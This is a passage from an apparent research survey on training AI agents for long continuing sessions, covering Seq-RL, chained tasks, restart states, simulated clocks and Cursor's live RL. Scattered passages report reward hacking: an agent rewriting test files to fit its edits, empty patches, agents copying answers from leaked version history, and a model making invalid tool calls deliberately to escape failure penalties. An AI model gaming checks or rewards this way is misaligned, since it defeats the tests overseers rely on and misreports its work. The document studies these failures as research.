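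Some inconsistency is expected in continuing sessions because each attempt follows a different history, whereas attempts in fresh sessions start from identical conditions. But a user still gets an agent whose success depends more on what it happened to do earlier.

### Less reading and more reuse

All three models wrote 20 to 60 percent less text per task in continuing sessions. On the phone tasks, the drop began with the second task, long before the context window was full. Writing less doesn't necessarily reduce the compute a long session needs, because the model has to process a longer history at every turn.

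In the coding sessions, the models looked at 24 to 32 percent fewer files and started editing sooner. Opus 4.6 made its first edit after 12.6 turns on average, compared with 19.7 in fresh sessions. Starting sooner is sensible for an agent that already knows the code, and it didn't reduce accuracy much for Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. DeepSeek v4 Pro halved its turns and made broad edits early. It also changed existing test files to fit its edits 542 times, compared with 56 times in fresh sessions.

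The drop in checking by these models came mainly from reading less code, since the share of their turns spent on testing rose. DeepSeek used about two test turns per task in both fresh and continuing sessions, an estimate obtained by multiplying that share by the number of turns. A smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, did cut back on testing, from an average of 3.8 test turns per task in fresh sessions to 1.1 in continuing ones. It also increasingly submitted patches that changed nothing, and its success on the coding tasks fell from 45.8 to 25.6 percent.

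The phone's search tool couldn't combine certain conditions, such as a contact being Swedish and under 40, so agents saved effort by writing scripts that downloaded the contacts and filtered them. A careful script kept downloading until it had as many records as the phone reported in total, but the contacts script described earlier stopped at a fixed limit. In a continuing session, such a shortcut can spoil every later task that uses the script, and the agent has little reason to reread one that seems to work.

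### Why a larger context window made accuracy worse

The coding sessions were too long for the models' 200,000-token context windows, so the harness summarized GPT-5.4's history a median of seven times per repository. Details lost in these summaries seemed a likely cause of the failures. To test this, Froger and colleagues raised the window to a million tokens, which kept nearly the whole history.

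Every model did worse than in fresh sessions, GPT-5.4 by 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 by 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro by 15.1. Poor summaries therefore can't be the main cause. Froger and colleagues point to earlier research in which models became less accurate as their input grew, even when they could still find the relevant information.

The models also put in less work as the history grew. DeepSeek wrote 29 percent as much text in the two tasks before a summary as it did in fresh sessions, and 46 percent as much in the two tasks after. Its success rate didn't change measurably after the summary, so the extra effort may not have been enough to help, or reduced effort may not be what causes the failures.

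A small context window also caused problems. With 32,000 tokens, agents had to summarize in the middle of phone tasks, and their accuracy in fresh sessions fell by 2 to 12 points. Because a smaller window reduces the problems of long histories but loses more information in summaries, Froger and colleagues turned to training.

### Six tasks after a frozen history

Sequential reinforcement learning (Seq-RL) starts with 27,000 phone tasks that people wrote and checked. The developers arranged these into 1,600 sequences of up to 50 tasks. Running a full sequence for every training attempt would take too many resources, so they trained on six tasks from each.

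First, the untrained model, Muse Glimmer-30B, works through the beginning of a sequence of tasks until its history exceeds about 100,000 tokens. By then the harness may have summarized the history, in some sequences two or more times. When the current task ends, the system saves everything, including the conversation, the files and the contents of the apps. This saved state stays the same throughout training. It contains many mistakes, because the model fails about three quarters of the tasks in it.

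From each saved state, the current model then makes eight separate attempts at the next six tasks, with no reset between tasks. The system trains only on text the model writes during these six tasks, including any summaries.

Each task $i$ gets a local reward

$$r_i = 0.85\,y_i + 0.15\,F_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. $F_i$ gives partial credit for making the right changes in the apps. If $p$ is the number of correct changes divided by the correct and harmful changes together, and $q$ is the share of the required changes that the agent made, then

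$$F_i = \frac{5pq}{4p+q}.$$

This formula penalizes omissions more than extra changes. An agent that makes three of four required changes and no harmful ones gets 0.79, while one that makes all four and one harmful change gets 0.95.

The reward used for training also depends on the tasks that follow:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 0.85\,r_i + 0.15\,\dfrac{1}{6-i}\displaystyle\sum_{j=i+1}^{6} r_j & \text{if } i<6, \\ r_6 & \text{if } i=6. \end{cases}$$

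Suppose an agent writes a contacts script with a fixed limit during the first task. The task succeeds, but the script later causes three of the other five tasks to fail. Leaving partial credit aside, the first task's reward is $0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.91$. It would have been 1 if the agent had written a careful script and all six tasks had succeeded. The careless script therefore lowers the reward by 0.09, while failing the first task would have lowered it by 0.85.

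The method is group-relative, so it subtracts the same average from every $R_i$. This average covers all eight attempts and all six positions, weighted by the amount of text. Because $R_1$ depends on the sixth task, the system can't fully score the first task until the attempt ends, and longer chains lengthen that wait.

The model learned far more from the same 9,600 tasks when they were chained together than when it did them one at a time. Over the training run, the average local reward rose only from 0.537 to 0.555 when each task started in a fresh session, but from 0.232 to 0.443 when tasks came after a long history. Before training, the model could already do most of what it would learn on the isolated tasks, but not in a session full of old work.

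### What the frozen history contributed

Froger and colleagues compared four ways of training on these tasks. The table shows success in continuing sessions, and its last column shows how far each model fell below its own coding result in fresh sessions.

| Training | Finding information | Carrying out actions | Coding | Coding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 84.4% | 25.6% | 20.2 points |
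| Single tasks | 87.9% | 82.1% | 24.4% | 21.9 points |
| Single tasks after a frozen history | 92.1% | 85.1% | 41.3% | 6.3 points |
| Six tasks, no frozen history | 90.1% | 85.1% | 36.9% | 10.7 points |
| Seq-RL: six tasks after a frozen history | 92.5% | 86.3% | 42.0% | 6.0 points |

Seq-RL cut the coding gap to 6.0 points, although its training contained no software engineering and used a different harness. It improved results in all 11 repositories. The model went back to testing its work, with 2.7 test turns per task, but still wrote less than half as much text as in fresh sessions. It was still less consistent in continuing sessions, where it solved 28.8 percent of the coding tasks in all three attempts, compared with 41.0 percent in fresh sessions.

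The third row is the most informative. Agents in this group trained on one task at a time, each after a frozen history, and came within 0.4 to 1.2 points of the full method on all three tests, well within the margins of error. This training did not reward agents for leaving good scripts or notes behind, because each episode ended with its task. The model's main weakness therefore seems to have been working badly from a long, messy history, and practice with such histories was enough to correct most of it.

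It is less clear which part of the history mattered. Each history combined a large amount of text with summaries, old files and the results of failed tasks. A control with an equally long history of successful tasks, or with 100,000 tokens of unrelated text, could separate these factors, but Froger and colleagues report neither. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of a damaged environment, lossy summaries, stale beliefs and reduced effort.

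The evidence for rewarding later success is weak. When the developers kept the same histories and six-task chains but set $R_i = r_i$, so that each task was rewarded only for its own result, coding success in continuing sessions was 39.1 percent. That was 2.9 points lower than with the full reward and slightly lower than in the group that trained on single tasks after a frozen history, but all these differences could be due to chance. The test was also poorly suited to revealing a benefit, because people had written the tasks independently and success on later tasks counted for only 15 percent of the reward. Chains of tasks that depend on one another might show a larger benefit.

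Seq-RL agents, which trained on six-task chains, did write 21 to 41 percent less text and take fewer turns than agents trained on single tasks after a frozen history. Their training took more compute, about 25,000 GPU-hours compared with 19,000. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy could reasonably choose the single-task method.

Seq-RL may have wider benefits. On MemoryArena, a benchmark where later sessions depend on earlier ones, it raised success on physics problems from 35 to 55 percent, while training on isolated tasks lowered it to 25 percent. Froger and colleagues didn't run the frozen-history control on this benchmark, so the gain may not come from training on chains. They also trained only one model, with 30 billion parameters, and the gap is much smaller for stronger models such as GPT-5.4.

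### Writing notes for the next task

*Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) passes only a short note from one task to the next, whereas the agent in *No Reset* inherits its whole session. The chains in *Connect the Dots* alternate between episodes in which the agent attempts a task and episodes in which it updates the note. To update the note, the agent reads the old one and the record of the task it has just attempted.

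One of the test worlds is a game in which the agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The agent has four buttons, one for each direction, but doesn't know which is which. The assignment is random for each chain and stays the same throughout. If the agent starts a chain with holes on three sides, its first move is fatal 75 percent of the time, however well it reasons. An agent that works out what the buttons do and writes it down can do much better on the next map.

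With four tasks in a chain and $r_\ell$ as the reward for task $\ell$, the return for task $j$ is the average

$$R_j = \frac{1}{5-j}\sum_{\ell=j}^{4} r_\ell.$$

The first task's return is the average of the results of all four tasks, so its own result counts for a quarter. In Seq-RL, the current task counts for 85 percent. An agent trained with the average has much more reason to spend a few moves finding out what the buttons do. Each note gets the average reward of the tasks that follow it, plus a small reward for correct formatting, so the system doesn't need a separate judge of note quality. Chen and colleagues compare each return only with returns at the same position in other attempts, because later tasks are easier for an agent with good notes.

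Training raised the success rate of the small model Qwen3-8B from 18 to 45 percent on the first task and from 28 to 76 percent on the fourth, so the gap between the two grew from 10 to 31 points. Better play alone would have helped on both tasks, so the wider gap is good evidence that the agent learned to write and use notes. The trained model also did better on larger maps and on chains of eight tasks.

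Notes help only if the tasks have something in common. In a simulated computer terminal, where the tasks in a chain were largely unrelated, Chen and colleagues found no improvement from earlier to later tasks. Notes can even hurt performance. In another game, which rewards finding efficient routes across a grid, Qwen3.6-27B before training did best on the first task and worse on later ones, when it had its own notes and a partial map to consult. After training, it did better on later tasks than on the first.

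The button assignments never change during a chain, so a correct note stays correct. The prompt warns the agent that its environment might change, but an agent that ignores the warning does just as well. A frozen sandbox has the same limitation. Reassigning the buttons between the third and fourth tasks would test whether the agent notices that its note is out of date. Chen and colleagues leave changing environments to future work.

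### Chains of computer tasks

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents 347 chains of two to four tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer through its screen. It uses the chains only for testing. In one version, the agent gets all the tasks in a single prompt. In the other, it gets each task after finishing the previous one, and the desktop stays as the agent left it.

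GPT-5.5 did best, completing 15 percent of the chains with a single prompt and 31 percent when the tasks arrived one at a time. These rates sound low, but most of the drop is arithmetic. In the second version, it succeeded on 63 percent of the individual tasks. If successes were independent and chains of two, three and four tasks equally common, it would complete about

$$\frac{0.63^2 + 0.63^3 + 0.63^4}{3} \approx 27\%$$

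of the chains. The result therefore gives no sign that failures on one task cause failures on the next. Siu and colleagues also didn't run the same tasks separately for comparison, so ChainWorld can't show how much a continuing session costs an agent.

A language model classified 320 failed runs by their main cause. When tasks arrived one at a time, 15 percent of failures involved an agent that took at most one action on a later task before declaring it done, compared with 1 percent when the tasks came in a single prompt. This resembles the empty patches from Muse Glimmer-30B. Siu and colleagues ran each model only once per chain and version, but the two benchmarks use different models and tasks, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to either one.

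The two versions also grade damage to earlier work differently. With a single prompt, the graders check all the work at the end. With separate prompts, they check each task as soon as it is finished, so an agent can ruin an earlier document without losing credit for it. Training an agent to protect its earlier work would require checking that work again at the end of the chain.

A chain can also be one project that grows in stages. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes TerminalHorizon, a system that generates command-line tasks and then extends them with new requirements. These serve the same goal, but the original solution doesn't meet them, so the agent has to build on its earlier results. For example, a later stage may require the agent to diagnose the effects of something it did before.

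The system also checks that a task requires the intended work. An agent that had no part in creating the task tries to solve it, and the system examines its approach. If the environment already contains a function that the agent was supposed to write, the agent may only need to change a single number. In that case, the system rebuilds the task without the function.

Zou and colleagues trained a model to imitate 2,852 solutions by a stronger model, averaging 52.8 turns each. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 46.82 to 60.67 percent. In one 12-hour research task, the original model rated its work excellent and stopped after 12 minutes. The trained model kept experimenting, identified its own measure of progress as misleading, and ended with a hidden score 27 percent higher.

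This is a large improvement from little data. But Zou and colleagues report no comparison with unextended tasks of similar quality, so the gain may come from learning the stronger model's habits rather than from the chains. The method also trains the agent by imitation instead of reinforcement learning, so it never experiences the later consequences of its own mistakes during training.

### Chained problems and the proof for a curriculum

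Chaining mathematics problems takes much less work than chaining computer tasks. *h1* links simple school problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. The answer to the first problem might be a babysitter's earnings, the second problem might use ten times that amount as the price of a wallet, and the third might use the second answer as the length of a letter. The model gets a reward only if its final answer is right.

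Before training, Qwen-2.5-3B solved 82.8 percent of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved about 69 percent of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1 percent. Carrying a result from one problem to the next therefore seems to require something beyond solving each problem. The researchers trained the model on chains that grew from one problem to five, and compared this with three alternatives that used the same amount of computation.

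| Training | One problem | Three problems | Five problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| Five-problem chains only | 82.7% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

Only the curriculum, which lengthened the chains in stages, clearly improved results on long chains. The accompanying proof shows why the curriculum can be so much more efficient. Let $q_j$ be the probability that the model gets step $j$ right if all the earlier steps were right. The probability of getting the first $h$ steps right is then $s_h = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_h$.

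With a single reward at the end, the strength of the learning signal relative to its noise is proportional to $N s_h$, where $N$ is the number of attempts per update. If every $q_j$ is around 0.5, $s_{20}$ is about one in a million, so a developer who trains directly on 20-step chains would need on the order of a million attempts per update to learn anything useful.

A curriculum trains on one step first, then two, and so on. It moves on only when the model gets the newest step right with probability $1-\varepsilon$. To succeed on the full chain of $H$ steps with probability $c$, it is enough that

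$$(1-\varepsilon)^H = c, \quad\text{so}\quad \varepsilon \approx \frac{-\ln c}{H}.$$

The model now reaches the newest step most of the time. Each stage is hardest near its end, when only about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts still fail at that step, so the number of attempts needed is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. For 20 steps and $c = 0.5$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.035 and $1/\varepsilon$ is about 29. The number of attempts per update grows linearly with the length of the chain instead of exponentially.

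The proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that each step needs a separate skill, apart from a shared ability to solve single problems. It also assumes that the model doesn't forget what it has learned and can't recover from a mistake. A curriculum reduces the number of attempts, but its last stage still needs full-length ones.

The same analysis gives a similar result for rewards at every step. The chains in Seq-RL and *Connect the Dots* have a reward for each task, so they largely avoid the exponential problem. An agent that fails the first of six phone tasks can still earn rewards on the other five.

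A curriculum may also be unnecessary if success is common enough from the start. *R-HORIZON* (2025) links harder mathematics problems in a similar way and requires every answer in a chain to be correct. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3 percent of single problems from AIME 2025 but only 24.6 percent of five-problem chains, about half the rate expected if errors were independent. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a mix of lengths from one to four solved 47.8 percent of chains of eight easier problems, compared with 8.4 percent after training on single problems. Mixing lengths had failed in *h1*, but *R-HORIZON* used only chains that the model was expected to solve more than a quarter of the time. That difference fits the proof, in which the outcome depends on how often an attempt earns a reward.

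On AIME 2024, training on pairs of problems beat training on single problems by 17.4 points on pairs and also by 7.5 points on single problems. Rewarding the model only when both answers were right, rather than whenever the last one was, added another 4.7 points on pairs. When models rechecked their work on chains, they mostly looked at the current problem, a weakness that matters for state drift. In more than half of the problems, they never looked back at an earlier one. Training on chains made them look back more often.

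### Which of the four obstacles a chain contains

| Obstacle | What a chain can contain | What these chains leave out |
|---|---|---|
| State drift | Wrong entries in apps, faulty files, misleading notes | Damage that takes days of work to build up |
| Stale assumptions | Scripts and memories that no longer fit the next task | Facts that change over weeks while the agent waits |
| Resource exhaustion | A context window that fills up | Money, disk space and other slow shortages |
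| Changing circumstances | New versions of the code between tasks | Unannounced changes while the agent works |

Chains reproduce state drift better than they reproduce the other obstacles. In the phone sessions, both the work and the record drift, because apps and notes carry over between tasks. In the coding sessions, mostly the record drifts, because the system replaces the faulty code before the next task. In a reasoning chain, only the model's earlier answers carry over.

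Stale assumptions appear in a more limited form. In the coding sessions, the repository moves to a later version between tasks, so what the agent remembers about a file may no longer be true, much as when colleagues change the code overnight. But the system tells the agent that the version has changed, whereas nobody told the camera company's agent that Dana had left.

Slow shortages are missing because six phone tasks don't take long enough to exhaust anything except the context window. Changing circumstances are mostly missing because developers remove them on purpose. Siu and colleagues rejected pairs of tasks in which the first would break the second, and Froger and colleagues ordered their phone tasks to avoid conflicts. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it removes situations in which an agent has to notice that its success on an earlier task is now blocking the current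 one.

A developer could choose tasks with these gaps in mind. One chain might contain a newsletter export, an import of 80 new customers, a second export and a check that no customers are missing. The chain could take less than an hour, and it would teach the agent about the fixed limit in its script because the import adds as many customers as 13 days of growth would.

### Grading shortcuts also carry over

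Without resets, an agent can also retain discoveries that its developer doesn't want it to keep. In an early run that they excluded from their results, Froger and colleagues set up the coding environment incorrectly and left the real developers' fixes in its hidden version history. Agents learned during the first tasks to copy the answers from there, and by the third task they succeeded every time. The flaw never showed up in fresh sessions, because each reset erased what the agent had found.

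A continuing session is useful as a test because it can expose a flaw that thousands of separate attempts miss. In training, such a flaw is more dangerous. Under the reward formula for Seq-RL, an agent that finds such a shortcut in the first task gets credit for that task and for the five later successes that the shortcut makes possible. In *Connect the Dots*, the agent could write the shortcut into its note, and the system would reward the note for being helpful. Resetting the environment after every sixth task would erase the shortcut from the files, but the training update would already have made the agent more likely to look for it again.

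## Late starting points, simulated time and learning from deployment

Episodes that chain a few tasks together end long before a disk fills up or an office manager leaves the job. If running every episode for weeks is impractical, a developer can still include such events by starting episodes from states saved late in longer runs, using a simulated clock to skip the hours when the agent has nothing to do, or training on records of agents already working for customers.

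### Starting late in a run

Suppose the camera company's disk will fill up on day 10. The developer lets an agent work until an hour before then, saves the machine's full state, and starts hundreds of two-hour episodes from copies of it. The long run happens only once, and the disk fills up during every episode unless the agent prevents it.

*Exploring Restart Distributions* (Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to Kakade and Langford, who showed in 2002 that, under certain conditions, agents learn their original task better if episodes start from a wider spread of states. Later researchers started agents at points along an expert's demonstration, or started them near the goal and gradually moved the start further away. Go-Explore, a method for Atari games, saved promising states, returned to them and explored from there.

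A restart distribution is the set of saved states from which an episode can start, and the probability of each. Tavakoli and colleagues built one from states that simulated robots had recently visited. Ordinary episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, while episodes from saved states lasted only 10. The short episodes supplied a tenth of all steps, so there were about 11 of them for every full-length one. They could be so short because a value model estimated the reward still to come. Results improved. However, extra starting points can bias learning, because a model that gets better in late states may get worse in ordinary ones. Keeping some ordinary starts limits this bias.

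Late starts can make a rare success much more common. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026), language models improved a program that plays a survival game, with the aim of reaching the eighth floor. An existing version played 16,384 game worlds, and the system saved each game at certain milestones. Runs that resumed from these saves reached the eighth floor about 35 times as often as runs from the beginning. If every successful run passes through a milestone $M$, then

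$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reach } M) \times V(M),$$

where $V(M)$ is the chance of success from $M$. Practice that starts at $M$ improves only $V(M)$, just as starting with a nearly full disk gives no practice in keeping it from filling up. The Craftax developers improved the latest stage first and then worked backwards, always measuring whether the program eventually reached the eighth floor. A change that rushed the player through an early stage in poor condition therefore scored badly.

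Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, use similar reasoning to train language-model agents. Training starts near the end of a successful run and moves the starting point back whenever the agent succeeds often enough. To judge an attempt's opening actions, the system continues $N$ times from the state $e$ that they lead to, and averages the rewards:

$$\hat V(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{e,j}.$$

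The advantage of an opening is $\hat V(e)$ minus the average for all openings in the group. Suppose a group has two openings, and only the first deletes old files. If six of eight continuations succeed after the first and two of eight after the second, the advantages are 0.25 and −0.25. The cleanup gets credit even though its benefit comes later. The continuations replace a value model, but running week-long ones would take a great deal of compute.

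With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 80.2 percent of WebShop's shopping tasks, compared with 56.8 percent with ordinary group-relative training. The lower figure comes from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

*Where to Start, How to Move* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026) varied the initial starting point but kept the same rule for moving it. On BFCL, a test of tool use, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.0 percent when training began near the end of a successful run and 55.0 percent when it began at the start. Ordinary group-relative training scored 52.0 percent and used more GPU time, because the agent had to generate more of each run itself. The researchers didn't repeat the training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

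### Starting from the agent's own mistakes

An agent that continues a successful run starts with clean work, but during a three-week job it is more likely to have its own earlier mistakes to deal with. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the strongest open-source model returned the computer to an earlier state less than 1 percent of the time. Extensive training to move tasks forward may have weakened this ability.

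*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to recover from its own failures on command-line tasks. When an attempt fails, the system saves the conversation and the state of the machine. The agent later makes 16 separate attempts to finish the task from that saved point, after reading in the prompt that its previous attempt failed and that nothing has been reset. Each training update combines eight groups of ordinary attempts with two groups of recovery attempts.

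The trained 9-billion-parameter model solved 34.8 percent of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 28.0 percent after standard group-relative training, a gain of about six tasks. It also recovered more often from all five types of error that Xie and colleagues examined, although it still failed to recover from four of them at least 68 percent of the time. Training attempts lasted at most 32 turns, so mistakes had little time to affect later steps.

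A saved state contains the errors of the model that produced it, and these become less typical of the current model as training changes it. ReTerm keeps its saved failures in a queue, uses the newest first and discards the oldest. This works well when a new failure takes minutes to produce. But at the pace of Alibaba's flagship run, a developer would update the model about 320 times during a three-week run, so the final state would contain mistakes by a much older version.

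The gains from Seq-RL's frozen histories show that old mistakes can still be useful practice. A developer could also let the current model work for a few hours from each saved state and then save the result, although errors from the earlier days would remain.

### What a saved state must include

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, save training runs so that they can continue after a hardware or software failure. They define the state after action $k$ as

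$$P_k = (L_k, F_k, R_k),$$

where $L_k$ is the model's context, $F_k$ the files and $R_k$ the running programs. All three must come from the same moment, or the conversation may describe a file that doesn't exist. As with resets, restoring the code repository isn't enough, and a disk snapshot leaves out running programs. Belayer tries to save everything while the model is writing its next response, when the environment would be idle anyway.

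Without the missing parts, a run may be unable to continue. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, built a task in which the agent's progress was stored in a database outside the code repository. New agents finished the task in four of five attempts from a full snapshot, but in none of five when they received only the code changes. Graviet works for Daytona, which sells the sandboxes used in the experiment, but the paper also reports that on five ordinary tasks, with the same token budget, fresh attempts succeeded 17 times out of 25 and the snapshot method only 6 times.

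Agents that continued from a snapshot often kept editing a wrong solution, and they did not have the earlier conversation. These experiments tested search at run time and did not involve training. In training, an inherited wrong solution can be useful if the agent overcomes it often enough to learn from doing so.

The state of outside services is harder to save. Belayer assumes that the agent can't change anything outside its sandbox. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records an undo action for each supported change to a remote service, such as writing the old values back to a database. After restoring a state, it also describes that state to the agent, because the agent's history may mention effects that no longer exist. But some effects can't be undone, such as a customer having read an email. For training, the camera company's customers and payment provider would need simulated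 replacements whose state can also be saved.

### Training without resets

Robots can't load a saved state, so someone may have to put a fallen robot back on its feet after every attempt. *Leave no Trace* (2017) reduces this work by training one policy to do the task and another to return to the starting position. Value models help the system end an attempt before the robot reaches a position it can't return from. The method still needs some manual resets, because the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has experienced that state or a similar one.

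According to *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021), learning without resets is hard even when neither the tasks nor the environment's rules change. Developers of software agents can easily reset a sandbox, so they have less need for a reset policy to save labour. But the camera company needs an agent that can undo its own changes, delete test databases and stop programs it no longer needs. A developer could train these skills by making the agent return the machine to a working state before the next task begins.

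### Skipping idle time

*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Apple that uses a simulated clock to skip idle time. The clock runs at normal speed while the agent works, then jumps to the next scheduled event when the agent and its background jobs are idle. The agent's software sees the simulated date, so a job scheduled for 2 a.m. runs when the simulated clock reaches that time.

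The system ran MetaClaw, a benchmark with 30 workdays of tasks spread over 40 calendar days, in a median of 5.9 hours. If the agent is busy for a fraction $f$ of the simulated time, and jumps take no time, the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{f}.$$

In MetaClaw, $f$ was about 0.6 percent and the median speed-up was 162. An agent that worked eight hours every day would have a speed-up of only 3. Simulations such as Vending-Bench avoid this limit by assigning each action a fixed amount of simulated time.

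Jung and colleagues also used the system to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. It worked through the first 20 days while a larger model, which had seen feedback on each task, provided the training signal. On days 21 to 30, accuracy rose in all six combinations of harness and memory system, by 0.8 to 11.8 points, and three of the gains were statistically significant. With one memory system, the trained model recorded why a fact mattered in 19.6 percent of its notes, up from 1.1 percent.

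This experiment shows that an agent can learn from a simulated month in which files and memories carry over. But the small model learned by imitating the larger one's preferences, not from rewards for later results, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can learn to prevent a problem weeks in advance. Jung and colleagues found no accelerated clock in the four other training systems they compared.

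### What a fast clock preserves and loses

A simulation can run through a day in a second and still subtract the 12 gigabytes of disk space used that day. It can also deliver a bill on its due date, or a complaint three simulated weeks after a bad order. *MerchantBench* (2026) simulates 365 days of running an online shop, where news from suppliers arrives immediately but order results arrive much later. The best combination of model and harness ended with 27.3 percent of human players' average net assets. Delayed consequences can therefore remain difficult for agents even when a simulated year passes quickly.

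People are harder to include in a simulation. *CoffeeBench* fills its supply chain with six AI agents that negotiate and trade with one another. They can react to an offer in ways that a fixed formula can't, but they may not behave like real farmers or shopkeepers. For example, a simulated owner won't get tired of approval requests unless the developer adds that behavior.

Moving the simulated clock forward also doesn't reproduce all the ways software changes over time. A licence may expire on the simulated date, but the payment provider's interface changes only if the developer has written a new version. Skipping time can also keep gradual faults from appearing. A program that uses a little more memory every hour would cause trouble after ten real days, but not if the clock skips most of those hours.

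A compressed run also has much less history than one in real time. In YC-Bench, by He and colleagues, a simulated year takes hundreds of turns, while an agent that acted once a minute for three real weeks would take about 30,000 actions. The simulated company can accumulate a year of debts and client relationships, but the agent gets little practice with the files, messages and summaries that a year of real work would produce.

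### Invented markets and replayed history

In many simulations, developers invent the rules for how the world changes. In the vending business of *EcoGym* (2026), hidden settings determine the effects of seasons and prices, and every order takes a fixed time to arrive. An agent that trains on thousands of simulated years could learn these rules instead of how to discover new ones. Chen and colleagues report that the strongest agents in CEO-Bench model the simulation in detail, writing programs that forecast customer losses, billing dates and future cash. Developers can make memorized rules less useful by changing the hidden settings and delivery times between episodes.

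Replayed history contains changes that no developer had to invent. KellyBench replays real football results, and Grady and colleagues built it with a protocol for reinforcement learning environments, so developers could train agents on earlier seasons. But a model may already know what happened. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which models recalled exact market values from before their training cutoff but none from after it. It also cites a study in which trading agents' risk-adjusted returns fell by 51 to 62 percent after the cutoff.

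The fall in returns doesn't prove that the agents had relied on memory, because market conditions also differ between the two periods, as *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) points out. The paper adds that removing names and dates may leave enough clues to identify an event. Using only data from after the model's cutoff reduces the problem, but a model whose cutoff was three months ago has only three months of history to train on, and repeated training on those months could teach it the results.

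*TEMPO* (2026) instead trains a model to reason only from information available before a given date, and prioritizes this over accurate prediction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RetailBench*, take a middle approach with a simulated supermarket based on real data. Such a simulation can produce new sequences of events that no model has seen, but it is only as realistic as the rules its developers derive from the data.

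### Training on customers' reactions

Cursor already trains its coding agent on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, dated March 2026 by Daily Dose of DS) explains that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training on real use also avoids another problem. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake.

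Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it, and converts their reactions into rewards. It updates the weights and tests the new version for regressions before release. The cycle takes about five hours, so the training data come from the current model or one very close to it. In a comparison between groups of users, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

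The model also found ways to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail the task. Discarding runs that reach a time limit has the same weakness. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. After monitoring showed the drop in edits, Jackson and colleagues changed the reward.

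### Late feedback, single runs and private data

Most of Cursor's users respond to an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result. If a result takes three weeks, Cursor could release about 100 new versions in the meantime. It would then have to train on the behaviour of a model it had long since replaced, or delay the next release. Partial feedback arrives sooner but may not reflect the damage. For example, an owner might approve the refund feature on day 5, a week before anyone notices the wrong refunds.

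Real runs also can't be repeated under the same conditions. Group-relative training compares several attempts from the same starting point, but the camera company has only one set of customers and one week in which the payment provider changes its interface. A value model could supply a baseline for a single attempt instead. Comparing large groups of users, as Cursor does, can show which version works better on average, but not which decision on day 3 saved a particular company.

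Privacy is another difficulty, and Jackson and colleagues don't discuss it. A three-week record of the camera company could contain customers' addresses, staff messages and passwords. The evidence that models recall exact market values suggests they might also reproduce these details. Removing the details before training would reduce the risk, but could also remove the fact that explains a failure, such as whose address the agent used after Dana left.

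A compromise is to build simulated runs from real ones. After a payment failure, for example, a developer could recreate the situation with invented customers, save it just before the failure, and let the agent practise from that point many times.

### How the methods compare

"Shown" in the table means researchers measured a benefit from training. "Inferred" means the method could provide practice with the obstacle, but researchers haven't tested whether it helps with that obstacle.

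| Obstacle | Late starting points | Simulated time | Learning from deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State drift | Shown for short runs: ReTerm's agent recovers from more of its own errors | Inferred: faulty files and notes can carry over for simulated weeks | Inferred: real errors can spread, but most feedback comes too early to capture this |
| Stale assumptions | Inferred: an old note can meet a changed environment | Inferred: a scheduled event can make a note outdated | Inferred: facts really change, but the agent may get no feedback about them |
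| Resource exhaustion | Inferred: an episode can start with a nearly full disk, but teaches prevention only if earlier stages also count | Inferred: simulated businesses contain shortages, but the published results come from tests | Inferred: real shortages occur, but each happens only once |
| Changing circumstances | Inferred: the developer must add changes after the saved point | Inferred: events can arrive on schedule, but only those the developer included | Inferred: unplanned changes occur, but no identical run exists for comparison |

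## Whether skills from short episodes carry over to long runs

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) extrapolates from the trend in AI progress that, within three years, agents will complete half of the easily checked, self-contained tasks that take a professional a month. A reader commenting on Redwood's site asked whether such an agent would need to train in a month-long environment. The reader expected the cost to be astronomical and wondered how any environment could capture the complexity of a job that involves real people.

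An agent may need less than a month to do a month of human work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times the speed, an agent would finish a month of about 170 working hours in 34 hours, which is still much longer than Alibaba's episodes. Working faster doesn't shorten waits, however, such as the three weeks a supplier might need to deliver an order.

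### Three views of what a long run requires

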